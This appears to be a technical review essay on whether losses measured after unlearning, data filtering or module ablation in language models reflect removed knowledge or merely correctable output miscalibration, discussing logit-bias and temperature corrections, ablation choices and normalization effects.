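For text labelled as forget, the whole network makes the prediction and the software computes gradients for all the weights. It then sets the retain weights' gradients to zero before the update, which is the masking in the method's name. Text that a classifier is unsure about goes into the unlabelled group. Forget passages in this group still mostly update the forget weights, because those weights already handle similar text. After training, the researchers set all the forget weights to zero.

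The rule for retain text gives a reason to expect suppressed vocabulary. It trains the network with the forget weights at zero, as they will be after ablation, and in that state a word found only in forget text is never correct. Zheng and colleagues' formula implies that this training steadily lowers the word's logit. Training on forget text raises the logit again, but mainly through the forget weights. Setting those weights to zero removes their upward contribution and leaves the downward one.

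One of the two main experiments removes Spanish from a bilingual model. Shilov and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku to translate TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic children's stories, into Spanish, and trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens in the two languages. A quarter of the English text had the retain label and the rest was unlabelled. The researchers moved varying amounts of Spanish into the unlabelled group to imitate a classifier that misses some of the forget set. Because many tokens occurred only in the Spanish stories, both languages updated the token embeddings, which ablation leaves in place. The model uses the same embeddings to read tokens and to predict them.

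In the other experiment, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and removed biology. Wikipedia's topic classifier assigned each article to one category, and biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. A tenth of the other text had the retain label. Here the embeddings counted as retain weights, so articles labelled as biology did not update them. They compared the method with a weak filter, which dropped the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science.

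### Fitting 50,257 biases

After training and ablation, Shilov and colleagues add a trainable logit bias for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. They fit these biases to minimise

$$L_{\text{forget}} + 100\,L_{\text{retain}},$$

using both forget and retain text, and then report the losses of the corrected model. The purpose is to undo loss spikes from relevant tokens whose probabilities are "potentially worse than random", as in the 11.85-nat example. The factor of 100 is there to stop the correction from lowering forget loss at the expense of retain loss.

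They fit biases to the filtered models in the same way, even though those models never trained on the labelled forget text. This makes the comparison much fairer, because otherwise only the ablated model would benefit from seeing how often each forget-set word occurs.

Both sets of trade-off curves and the distribution of per-token losses for the Wikipedia models use corrected losses. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, selective gradient masking had a higher forget loss at any given retain loss than a filter that missed the same 1%. Its final forget loss was almost the same as that of a model trained with a perfect filter. On Wikipedia, its biology loss was higher than either filter's at any given loss on general knowledge.

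The leakage measurements do not use the correction. Leakage is an estimate of how much the model learns from forget text that the labels missed. Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded each model's loss on Spanish. They then found the amount of Spanish that gave the same loss as the ablated model. In one run the labels had missed 144 million Spanish tokens, and the ablated model's loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000, which is a leakage of about 0.7%.

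Shilov and colleagues left out the correction here to reduce the number of settings and simplify the comparison across model sizes. But the ordinary models in the comparison had nothing ablated. If ablation suppresses Spanish tokens more than scarce training data does, the ablated model's raw loss is too high for the Spanish capability it retains. The model then appears to have learned from fewer Spanish tokens than it did, and the leakage figure is too low. This could also affect the finding that larger models leak less, if the amount of suppression changes with model size.

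### What one bias per token can repair

A fixed bias fully corrects a token's logit if the logit is too low by the same amount everywhere, but for many words the error varies with context. "Cell", for example, is common in biology but also occurs in prison stories. An altered model might predict it correctly in a prison story while giving it a logit 10 too low after "the membrane of the". Raising the logit by 10 everywhere would fix the prediction in biology text but would also make the model predict "cell" throughout the prison story.

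The factor of 100 determines how the fit settles this conflict. Averaging the gradient formula over a text shows that a token's bias stops moving when

$$c_F - \bar p_F = 100\,(\bar p_R - c_R),$$

where $c_F$ and $c_R$ are the token's actual frequencies in forget and retain text, and $\bar p_F$ and $\bar p_R$ are the average probabilities that the corrected model gives it there. The remaining shortfall on forget text must equal 100 times the excess on retain text.

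Suppose "cell" is one token in 1,000 in biology and one in 100,000 elsewhere. The model predicts it at the right rate on retain text, but its logit is 10 too low on biology. If a bias of $b$ multiplies the token's average probability by $e^b$, the condition gives a bias of about 0.7, so the correction recovers only 0.7 of the missing 10. With equal weights on the two losses, the bias would be 4.6. If the logit were instead 10 too low in both kinds of text, a bias of 10 would make both sides of the condition zero, and the factor of 100 would make no difference. The correction therefore works well for uniform suppression, but when suppression is confined to the forget subject, it leaves most of it in the reported loss.

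A fixed bias also cannot correct overconfidence like that of the earlier model with tripled logits. Correcting it requires fitting a temperature, and Shilov and colleagues fit only biases. The ablated network could be overconfident on biology because it learned to predict without its forget weights only on retain text, and nothing in that training controls its confidence on biology.

A more flexible correction could handle some of these cases. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) corrects classifiers that see inputs with parts deleted. It replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz+b$, where $W$ is a fitted matrix. Each corrected logit can then depend on all the original ones, which contain some information about the context. For the GPT-2 vocabulary, though, $W$ would have about 2.5 billion entries, ten times the number of parameters in the Wikipedia model, so the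 correction could learn a good deal of biology by itself.

Even the simple bias can add information the model lacked. Suppose "capsid" is one token in 100 in the forget text and absent from the retain text, and a filtered model gives it a probability of one in a million in every context. The loss on each occurrence is 13.8 nats. Because the probability is the same in every context, $\bar p_F = \bar p_R$, and the condition sets both to 0.01/101, or about one in 10,000. The loss on each occurrence falls to 9.2 nats, although the model still can't predict where the word will appear. Without the retain loss, the bias would raise the probability to one in 100 and reduce the loss to 4.6 nats. The factor of 100 therefore limits both how much vocabulary the correction can teach and how much suppression it can repair.

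Fitting biases to word counts is an old way of adapting a model to a new subject, and the resulting gain can easily be mistaken for recovery. In one of Yang's simulations, which used text with shifted word frequencies, a bias seemed to recover 25% of the loss added by random damage. The figure fell to 8% after subtracting the undamaged model's gain from its own bias. A fixed bias can even improve performance on tasks. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) reports that a bias learned from a model's own answers and their rewards raises base models' scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

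Because the filtered models get their own fitted biases, vocabulary taught by the bias is less of a threat to Shilov and colleagues' comparison than suppression that the bias fails to repair. The Spanish results offer some reassurance. Leftover suppression could have raised the ablated model's loss well above that of the perfectly filtered model, which was never taught Spanish, but the two losses were almost equal. The biology results are harder to interpret. The ablated model had a higher loss than either filtered model, perhaps because it learned less from biology passages inside other articles, as Shilov and colleagues argue. Suppression limited to biological contexts would produce the same result.

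### The missing measurement

How much the correction changes any of these results is unknown, because Shilov and colleagues never report the same model's loss both before and after it. Their code repository, safety-research's *Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM)*, describes a script that tracks calibrated loss at every checkpoint of the Spanish experiment, but its front page gives neither raw nor corrected losses. Measuring the effect of ablation would require the raw and corrected forget losses for both the ablated model and a filtered one. If the ablated model's loss fell by two nats and the filtered model's by half a nat, ablation would have added about 1.5 nats of suppression that a fixed bias can repair. If both fell by half a nat, the correction would mostly be fitting word frequencies, or raising the low probabilities that models ordinarily give to words that are never targets.

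Roland and colleagues mention no output correction in the post presenting their later method, which covers models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They do report that a small model with one story topic switched off performs almost identically to a model that never trained on that topic. This makes it less likely that switching off a module causes much extra suppression. It doesn't show that raw loss is a good measure of missing knowledge, because the model that never trained on the topic also assigns low probability to that topic's vocabulary.

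### Making a class of images look forgotten

Image classifiers show the problem clearly because they have few classes and often an explicit bias for each. Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes. Subtracting 15 from the bias of one class, with no other change, reduced accuracy on that class from 93.2% to zero. Accuracy on the other nine rose slightly, from 95.5% to 96.1%, because the network could no longer misclassify their images as the suppressed class. The same method reduced accuracy to zero on chosen classes in two harder datasets with 100 and 200 classes.

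Lowering the one bias leaves the features the network computes from every image exactly the same, and adding 15 to that bias brings the class back. Yet the change scores very well on the usual tests of unlearning, and it takes less than 0.001% of the time needed for retraining. Accuracy cannot distinguish this network from one retrained without the class, because both score zero on it.

Zheng and colleagues' stability scores imply that the forgotten class's bias differed from the average bias of the other classes by about 15 in the edited network and only 0.16 in the retrained one. The formula for absent classes correctly predicts the direction of the change in the retrained network, but the change is small, so that network's zero accuracy on the forgotten class must come almost entirely from its other weights.

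The experiment shows that a few biases can make a model appear to forget, but it gives little evidence that real unlearning methods work this way. Zheng and colleagues also tested seven published methods, and none left a gap larger than about 0.64. A gap of that size cuts a class's odds roughly in half, far too little to take a well-recognised class from 93% accuracy to zero.

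## How much loss a fixed output correction recovers

The closest measurement on real language models concerns loss added by training that wasn't meant to remove anything. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, or training it further on a new subject, usually makes it worse at predicting ordinary web text. Yang measured how much of this added loss a fixed logit bias and a temperature can undo, using 14 pairs of a base model and a model derived from it. Together, the two corrections recovered at most 36% of the added loss, and less than 6% in half of the pairs.

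### Fitting the corrections

The models have between 1 and 7 billion parameters and belong to three openly released families, OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2. Nine of the derived models went through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training typically starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers and continues with a method such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers. Four other derived models had further pretraining on maths or code. The last pair consists of an intermediate checkpoint of OLMo-2 1B and the final one.

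Yang fitted two corrections separately for each model, one with only a bias and one with a bias and a temperature. The fitting used documents from DCLM, a web text collection that is part of OLMo-2's pretraining data. Yang used about 900,000 tokens for fitting, another 100,000 for choosing among the fits, and a separate million for scoring.

To fit the biases, Yang divided how often each token occurred by the average probability the model gave it, added the log of that ratio to the token's bias, and repeated this up to 20 times. Yang then chose the candidate with the lowest loss on the selection text, including a candidate with no biases. When every token in the vocabulary could have its own bias, the candidate with no biases had the lowest loss for every released model, probably because most tokens are too rare in 900,000 tokens of text for a reliable estimate. Yang therefore allowed biases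 only for the 4,096 most frequent tokens. For the combined correction, Yang searched over temperatures from 0.25 to 4 and refitted these biases at each step.

### The symmetric recovered share

Let $L$ be a model's loss on the scoring text and $L^c$ its loss after its own fitted correction. The symmetric recovered share is

$$S_{\text{sym}} = \frac{(L_{\text{derived}} - L^c_{\text{derived}}) - (L_{\text{base}} - L^c_{\text{base}})}{L_{\text{derived}} - L_{\text{base}}} = 1 - \frac{L^c_{\text{derived}} - L^c_{\text{base}}}{L_{\text{derived}} - L_{\text{base}}}.$$

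The base model must get the same kind of correction because almost any model improves when someone tunes its outputs to a particular text. Suppose the base model has a loss of 2.50 nats and the derived model 2.80, and the corrections lower these to 2.44 and 2.71. The derived model's loss falls by 0.09 nats, which is 30% of the original 0.30 gap. The base model's loss also falls, by 0.06 nats, although it had forgotten nothing, so only the remaining 0.03 nats, or 10% of the gap, is related to the later training.

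Yang's simulation with shifted word frequencies supports this choice. When only the damaged model's gain was counted, the combined correction seemed to recover 47% of the rise in loss on the shifted text. The symmetric share, which also accounts for the undamaged model's gain, was 30%, almost the same as the 29% on the unshifted text. However, if a correction repairs a fault that both models have, the two gains cancel and the symmetric share is zero, even though both models improved.

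### Results for the 14 pairs

| Derived model | Added loss (nats) | Bias alone | Bias and temperature | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B SFT | 0.228 | 1.8% | 8.9% | 1.090 |
| OLMo-2 1B DPO | 0.419 | 6.5% | 23.4% | 1.195 |
| OLMo-2 1B Instruct | 0.423 | 6.0% | 23.4% | 1.199 |
| OLMo-2 7B SFT | 0.165 | 2.0% | 17.5% | 1.130 |
| OLMo-2 7B DPO | 0.329 | 3.8% | 33.5% | 1.257 |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 0.354 | 3.9% | 35.9% | 1.276 |
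| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.050 | 9.8% | 28.8% | 1.080 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Math | 0.485 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.056 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Coder | 0.135 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.018 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 0.028 | 4.2% | 5.8% | 1.016 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Math | 0.796 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.038 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Coder | 0.127 | 0.0% | −0.1% | 1.004 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B Instruct | 0.114 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 1.045 |
| OLMo-2 1B, final checkpoint | 0.012 | 0.0% | −0.5% | 1.004 |

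A bias alone always recovered less than 10% of the rise in loss. The best combined result was for OLMo-2 7B Instruct, where the correction recovered about 0.127 of 0.354 nats and left 0.227 nats unexplained. The two maths models had the largest rises in loss, and the correction recovered only about 1% of them.

The percentages can mislead when the gap is small. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's 28.8% is only 0.014 nats, while the 1.2% for the smaller maths model is about 0.010 nats. Yang's 95% intervals are narrow (9.2% to 10.4% for the largest bias-only figure), but they account only for the choice of scoring documents, not for variation between fits.

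### Overconfidence after preference training

A fitted temperature above 1 means the model was overconfident on the web text. Dividing logits by 1.276 turns a two-way confidence of 90% into 85%. The base models needed almost no adjustment, with temperatures from 0.996 to 1.013.

The training objectives offer an explanation. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, which stops pushing on a token's probability once it matches the token's real frequency. DPO instead minimises

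$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right),$$

where $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected answers, $\pi$ is the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squashes its input to a value between 0 and 1. Widening the gap between the two answers always lowers this loss, and nothing in it rewards matching real frequencies. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that DPO therefore pushes a model towards overconfidence in preferred outputs.

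The OLMo-2 checkpoints fit this account. At 7B, the DPO model's gap is 0.164 nats larger than the SFT model's, and the correction recovers 0.081 nats more, so about half of the loss added between these two checkpoints was correctable. The same calculation gives about 41% at 1B. For the SFT stage alone, the figures are 17.5% and 8.9%.

Not every assistant model shows the effect. The fitted temperatures for Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct and SmolLM2 Instruct were close to 1, and recovery was below 6% for both. Yang never fitted a temperature without a bias. For OLMo-2 7B, adding a temperature to the bias raises recovery from 3.9% to 35.9%, which suggests that the temperature accounts for most of the recovery, but the bias may also help more once the temperature is right.

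### Random damage also gives recovery

A recovered share of 30% does not prove that 30% of the damage was a bias or a change of temperature. Yang's control adds random noise to the output weights of a synthetic model with 400 tokens, which disturbs the logits differently in every context. Although Yang planted no bias or temperature change, the combined correction recovered 29% of the added loss, and the bias correction alone recovered 8%.

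A rough calculation accounts for the temperature part. The original weights had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the noise 0.25, so the damaged weights have a variance of $0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.3125$, and the original weights contribute 80% of it. The best guess at an original logit is therefore about 0.8 times the damaged one, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1.25. The noise spreads the logits out more than the remaining information justifies, which makes the damaged model overconfident. Lowering its confidence therefore reduces the loss, even though some of the information is gone.

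The recovered 29% is still calibration error, so raw loss overstated the damage by that much. We cannot tell from this share whether the intervention changed the outputs directly or damaged the weights that compute them. It is also not a threshold for the real models, because it comes from one level of damage and a fit that allowed a bias for every token.

### Reasons the true share could be higher

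Taken at face value, the study is decent evidence that simple output artifacts are often the smaller part of a rise in loss. In all 14 pairs, at least 64% of the gap remained after both corrections. But the share recovered depends on how well the corrections were fitted, and several choices could have kept it low. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the bias fit reached its limit of 20 steps while the selection loss was still falling. A one-step bias fitted to the scoring text recovered 15.8% for that model, against 9.8% on held-out text, though fitting and scoring on the same text overstates the recovery. Yang also left special tokens, such as those that mark the structure of a chat, out of every calculation, so the results omit any probability that an assistant model wrongly assigns to them in the middle of a web page.

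Restricting the fit to the 4,096 most frequent tokens of ordinary web text matters most for removal, because filtering or unlearning would suppress technical terms, and few of those are among the 4,096. A fit restricted this way could not raise the logit of a rare word like "capsid".

A low share doesn't rule out the output layer as a cause of the added loss either. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters on new text, mainly Korean, and measured how much their loss rose on other text, such as English and code. Tokens absent from the new text get the same fading downward push as a filtered vocabulary. But the Adam optimizer divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, so a tiny push that always points the same way moves the weights about as far as a large one. Raising a constant in that divisor from $10^{-8}$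 to $10^{-4}$, for the output layer only, makes the steps from these tiny pushes smaller. In seven of eight settings, this prevented between 39% and 68% of the added loss. The eighth, the smallest model, collapsed at its best learning rate.

Han and colleagues also tried to repair the damage after training by subtracting the movement that the unused tokens had in common. The best recovery on three models was 4.6%. During training, the other changes to the same weights had partly compensated for this common movement, so subtracting it alone left that compensation with nothing to offset. An output layer can therefore cause much of a rise in loss that no simple correction to it will later undo.

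Finally, the 14 pairs concern side effects on general text. Yang's results don't rule out the possibility that gradient ascent or ablation leaves more correctable error than ordinary fine-tuning does.

### Facts hidden by a shared shift

A correction can also fail because the error is constant only within one kind of context. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied such errors using facts about fictitious people. They trained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 people, A and B, until it could recall six attributes of every person, including birthplace and employer. For each attribute, group A's answers came from one half of a list and group B's from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half of each list.

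Recall of group A fell to 12%, yet for 86% of these facts the right answer still ranked first among the answers in A's half of the list. The errors came mostly from answers in the new half being ranked above the right one. As training continued, recall of A partly recovered, although the model never saw those people again, and then declined slowly. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A declined slowly without the sharp drop.

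For each old fact $a$, Palit and colleagues compared the current logits with those from before fine-tuning and split the difference into two parts:

$$\Delta z_a = c + v_a.$$

The shared part $c$ is the mean difference across all of A's facts about one attribute, such as birthplace, and $v_a$ is specific to each fact. Subtracting $c$ removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. In a second model with standard feed-forward layers, the same subtraction raised recall at the lowest point from 53% to 99%. At any moment, $c$ is a logit bias shared by every question about the same attribute. Computing $c$ required the logits from before fine-tuning, which someone with only the altered model would not have.

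The shift arises because questions about one attribute resemble each other. A training step on one new person also moves the model's internal states for everyone else, and early on all the new facts push the same way, towards B's half of the answers. Whether the shift keeps growing depends on what the new facts gain from it. In a minimal model of the process, with a shift of size $s$, its rate of change has the same sign as

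$$\sigma\,\gamma_{\text{shared}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{individual}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the part of the internal state that belongs to one fact alone. The two $\gamma$ terms measure how far the shared direction and the individual parts favour the correct new answers over the model's current predictions. At first the shared direction helps and the individual parts point to wrong answers, so the shift grows. Once the model has moved to the correct half of the answers, the shared direction no longer helps. Once it has learned the individual facts, $\gamma_{\text{individual}}$ becomes positive and the shift shrinks. This reversal depends on the normalization layers found in all standard transformers, and without them the old facts never came back. These layers hold each internal state at a fixed length, so a large shift shrinks the individual parts.

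The same thing happened in OLMo-2 1B, one of the base models in Yang's study. Palit and colleagues tracked 422 real facts, and the model recalled 87% of them. They fine-tuned the model on one of two kinds of new fact. One kind assigned real companies, cities and languages at random to invented people. The other matched real products to their manufacturers, where the type of product is a clue to the type of company.

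| New facts | Steps | Old facts recalled | After removing one direction | New facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% |

With the invented people, recall of the old facts began to return as the model learned the new ones, but with the products it kept falling, because a direction that gives some information about the manufacturer stays useful, so training does not remove it. In both cases most of the missing facts were still in the model. Deleting the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix brought them back, whereas deleting a random direction of the same size did nothing. The deletion also kept the loss on a sample of ordinary text close to its original value. However, it reduced recall of the new facts at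 step 400 from 90% to 40% for the people and from 100% to 66% for the products.

This weakens one reading of Yang's table, that whatever a fixed correction fails to recover is gone. The tracked questions in OLMo-2 vary in form, so Palit and colleagues had no single average shift to subtract from the logits and had to edit the weights instead. A bias fitted across all web text could miss such a shift entirely. However, the experiments measure recall of isolated facts in small models, so they don't show how much of the loss on web text comes from such shifts. Unlearning methods that train a model to give a stock refusal could plausibly create a similar shift, since their target answers also use only a small part of the vocabulary.

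### The same test on a deliberate removal

No published study appears to report what share of the rise in loss a fixed output correction recovers in an unlearned, filtered or ablated language model, so the available evidence is indirect. Shilov and colleagues come closest with a trained bias, but they don't report losses from before the correction.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, suppressed one feature in a tiny network that compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs the features. When only the output layer could change, restoring a single bias to its earlier value raised detection of the suppressed feature from 0.505 to 0.815, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the compressing layer could change at the same rate as the output layer, restoring the bias gave only 0.501, so the fixed correction worked only when the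 suppression was confined to the output layer.

*Compared to What?* reports that negative preference optimization lowered language models' log-probability of correct answers by 10 to 17 nats even for control subjects that no model had learned about. For answers the method was meant to remove, it fell by a further 8 to 10 nats on GPT-2 and 13 to 32 on Qwen3. The drop shared with the control subjects cannot be lost knowledge. A fixed correction might recover some of it, but nobody has fitted one. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) likewise finds that gradient ascent and negative preference optimization overshoot. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, they ended at a KL divergence of 0.7 to 1.2 from a model retrained without the data, compared with about 0.1 for methods that aim to restore the earlier distribution.

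A direct test could use models like those of Roland and colleagues, who trained 800-million-parameter networks on the same corpus in three ways: with all the data, with virology filtered out, and with a removable virology module. They also compared these models with unlearning applied after training.

1. Split virology papers by document into fitting, selection and scoring sets, with a matching split of general text.
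2. For every model, fit a temperature alone, a bias alone and both together, allowing biases for the tokens that are frequent in the virology papers.
3. Report raw and corrected losses on both kinds of text, with the all-data model as the base and the filtered model as the never-taught reference.
4. Plant a known bias against virology terms in the all-data model, to check that the fit can find one.
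5. Add noise to the all-data model's output weights until its raw virology loss matches the unlearned model's, and fit the same corrections to it.

The fourth step helps avoid repeating the full-vocabulary fits that selected no bias, and the fifth shows how much recovery to expect from plain damage.

The recovered share alone would not show whether the unlearned model still has the knowledge. Suppose the raw virology losses are 2.0 nats for the all-data model, 2.6 for the never-taught one and 4.5 for an unlearned one, and correction brings the first two to 1.95 and 2.45. If correction brings the unlearned model to 2.20, the symmetric share is 90%, and its corrected outputs still predict virology better than the never-taught model's. If its loss falls only to 2.90, the share is still 62%, but the corrected loss is above the never-taught model's 2.45. The knowledge might then be gone, or it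 might be masked by a shift like the one in Palit and colleagues' experiments, which a correction that is the same in every context might not undo.

The test would take little compute because the models are already trained. Yang's original sweep over all 14 pairs took about 13.5 hours on an A100, a common data-centre chip.

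## Loss after deleting part of a network

Deleting part of a trained network can give the remaining parts inputs they never received in training. The loss then rises both because information is missing and because the remaining parts handle the unfamiliar inputs badly, but only the rise from missing information is evidence that the capability was removed.

### Why zero is not neutral

Each attention head and feed-forward layer of a transformer reads a running total of earlier outputs, called the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. During training, later layers adapt to the totals they receive. If a component usually outputs about 5, later layers come to depend on that 5, even though a constant contains no information about the text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

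Suppose one component outputs 7.2 when the evidence favours answer A and 2.8 when it favours answer B. The next layer subtracts 5 and uses the result, 2.2 or −2.2, as A's logit minus B's. The model is therefore 90% confident in the favoured answer, and it is right 90% of the time. A and B are each the correct answer half the time.

| Component's output | Gap between the logits | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
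| Intact | 2.2 or −2.2, usually correct | 0.325 |
| Always 0 | Always −5 | 2.507 |
| Taken from a random other question | 2.2 or −2.2 at random | 1.204 |
| Always 5, the mean | Always 0 | 0.693 |

After any of the three replacements, the model has no information about the question. Losing that information raises the loss by 0.368 nats, from 0.325 to 0.693. Zeroing the component raises the loss by 2.182 nats, so about 83% of that rise comes from the false signal that the answer is always B.

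In this example, adding a bias of 5 to the logit would correct the false signal, so the extra loss is calibration error. In a deep network, the wrong value passes through many more layers before the output and can corrupt information from other components. That damage increases refinement loss too, and a fixed output correction can't undo it, so even the corrected loss can overstate how much knowledge the deleted part held.

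### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

The distinction between missing and misleading information comes from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), which calls the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. A replacement value can spoof later layers by making the network treat one prompt like another. It can also conflict with the outputs of other components and produce internal states that never occurred in training.

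Their remedy is to replace the component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; E\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(X),\, M(X))\big].$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_a(X)$ is its prediction with the component's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. No formula gives $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean output and improve it by gradient descent.

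No replacement that ignores the prompt can produce a smaller average gap than the optimal constant does. Such a replacement is either a single constant or a value drawn at random, independently of the prompt. If it is random, its gap is an average of the gaps for individual constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. Because the optimal constant also contains no information about the prompt, any additional gap under another method is entirely due to spoofing.

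Li and Janson measured the gaps in GPT-2 Small by ablating one attention head or feed-forward layer at a time. In each prompt, two people went to a shop and one gave something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient.

| Ablation | What replaces the component's output | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 11.1% |
| Mean | Its average output over the prompts | 33.0% |
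| Resample | Its output on another prompt, drawn at random | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual | Its output on the same prompt with different names | 88.9% |
| Optimal | The constant with the smallest gap | 100% |

So for the median component, almost nine-tenths of the gap under zero ablation came from spoofing. Counterfactual ablation comes close to the optimal result because the replacement fits the rest of the prompt. But it requires a suitable altered version of each prompt, and virology papers have no obvious equivalent.

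These shares come from one narrow task in a model with 124 million parameters, so we can't use them to estimate how much of a rise in biology loss is due to spoofing. The gap also measures distance from the intact model's predictions, whereas a removal test measures errors on real text. And a constant fitted on virology papers can make the field's vocabulary more likely by signaling that the text is about virology. A fair comparison would give a filtered model similar help, as with the trained logit bias.

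### What later studies found

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, adopted optimal ablation as one way to find circuits, which are small sets of components that can perform a task by themselves. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it. Li and Janson had found that the best circuits with 1,000 connections had a gap 62% lower under optimal ablation than under mean ablation, and 88% lower than under resampling.

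The choice of replacement matters less for some questions. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven percentage points of each other when the experiment deleted the components that a prediction needed. Losing a necessary component probably breaks the prediction whatever replaces it. In the reverse test, which kept only those components, the prediction survived in 33% of cases under zero ablation and 3% under resampling. Zeroing everything else also deleted components that had suppressed the prediction, so zero ablation can make damage look smaller as well as larger.

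The problem can remain even when the replacement activations are real. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines methods that copy activations between prompts. According to the summary in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), these methods commonly create internal states unlike natural ones, though the difference is sometimes harmless. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) applies the same argument outside language models, to layered security filters, since removing one filter changes what the later ones receive.

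Deleting a component sometimes raises the loss only slightly because other components take over its work. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for these backups, which make a component seem less important than it is. But when the goal is to remove a capability, the small rise in loss accurately reflects the result, because the model still has the capability.

### Rescaling by the final normalization

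Just before computing the logits, a transformer normalizes the residual stream. In GPT-2 this step, called LayerNorm, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the internal state and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},$$

followed by a learned scale and shift. Every component contributes to $\sigma$, so deleting one rescales the contributions of all the others.

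If a component's output was uncorrelated with the rest and made up a share $v$ of the variance, deleting it multiplies the remaining contributions to the logits by $1/\sqrt{1-v}$. With $v = 0.36$ they grow by a quarter, and with $v = 0.75$ they double. Doubling the logits of the 90% model raises its confidence to 98.8% and its loss from 0.325 to 0.452 nats, although its answers stay the same. If the component had instead been cancelling other outputs, deleting it would increase $\sigma$ and make the model less confident.

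In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) subtracted each attention head's output from GPT-2 Small's final state and measured the change in the correct token's logit. The usual estimate, which keeps $\sigma$ fixed, differed from the true change by 49% on average.

If a deletion changes $\sigma$ by the same factor in every context, a single fitted temperature can correct the logits. If the factor varies, a single temperature will be too high for some contexts and too low for others.

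### Neurons that control confidence

Some neurons appear to control the model's confidence through this rescaling. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons, which earlier researchers had noticed in the last layer of GPT-2. These neurons have unusually large output weights but write almost entirely to directions that hardly affect the logits. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions among the 768 dimensions of its internal state. The neurons can still increase $\sigma$, which shrinks all the logits and makes the model less confident.

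To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its mean and measured the average absolute change in loss. They then repeated the ablation with $\sigma$ held at its original value. For the strongest entropy neurons, about 80% of the effect went through the normalization in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, compared with 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating these neurons changed the entropy of the output but hardly changed which token ranked first.

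One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small reduces the model's confidence when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100-token passages twice in a row and, during the second copy, capped the neuron at its mean activation from the first. The entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, capping the neuron slightly lowered the loss where the model was right and sharply raised it where the model was confidently wrong.

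These gains and losses partly offset each other in the average. Baroni and colleagues ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium one at a time, and each ablation raised the average loss. The same ablations had no effect in a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without normalization layers. That version was more confident than the original, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86, but its loss on a varied collection of text was only about 0.1 nats higher. Losing entropy neurons is therefore unlikely to explain a one-nat rise in loss, although the fine-tuning may have made up for some of the damage.

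Deleting another part of the network can also disable this control. The neuron that responds to repetition depends on attention heads in earlier layers that detect the repetition. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled the main head, the neuron's average activation on repeated text fell from about 9 to about 4.

Stolfo and colleagues also identified token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the log of its frequency. These neurons move the output towards or away from the distribution in which each token's probability is its overall frequency, regardless of context. One such neuron in Pythia 410M makes the model less confident by promoting rare tokens and suppressing common ones, apparently because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often.

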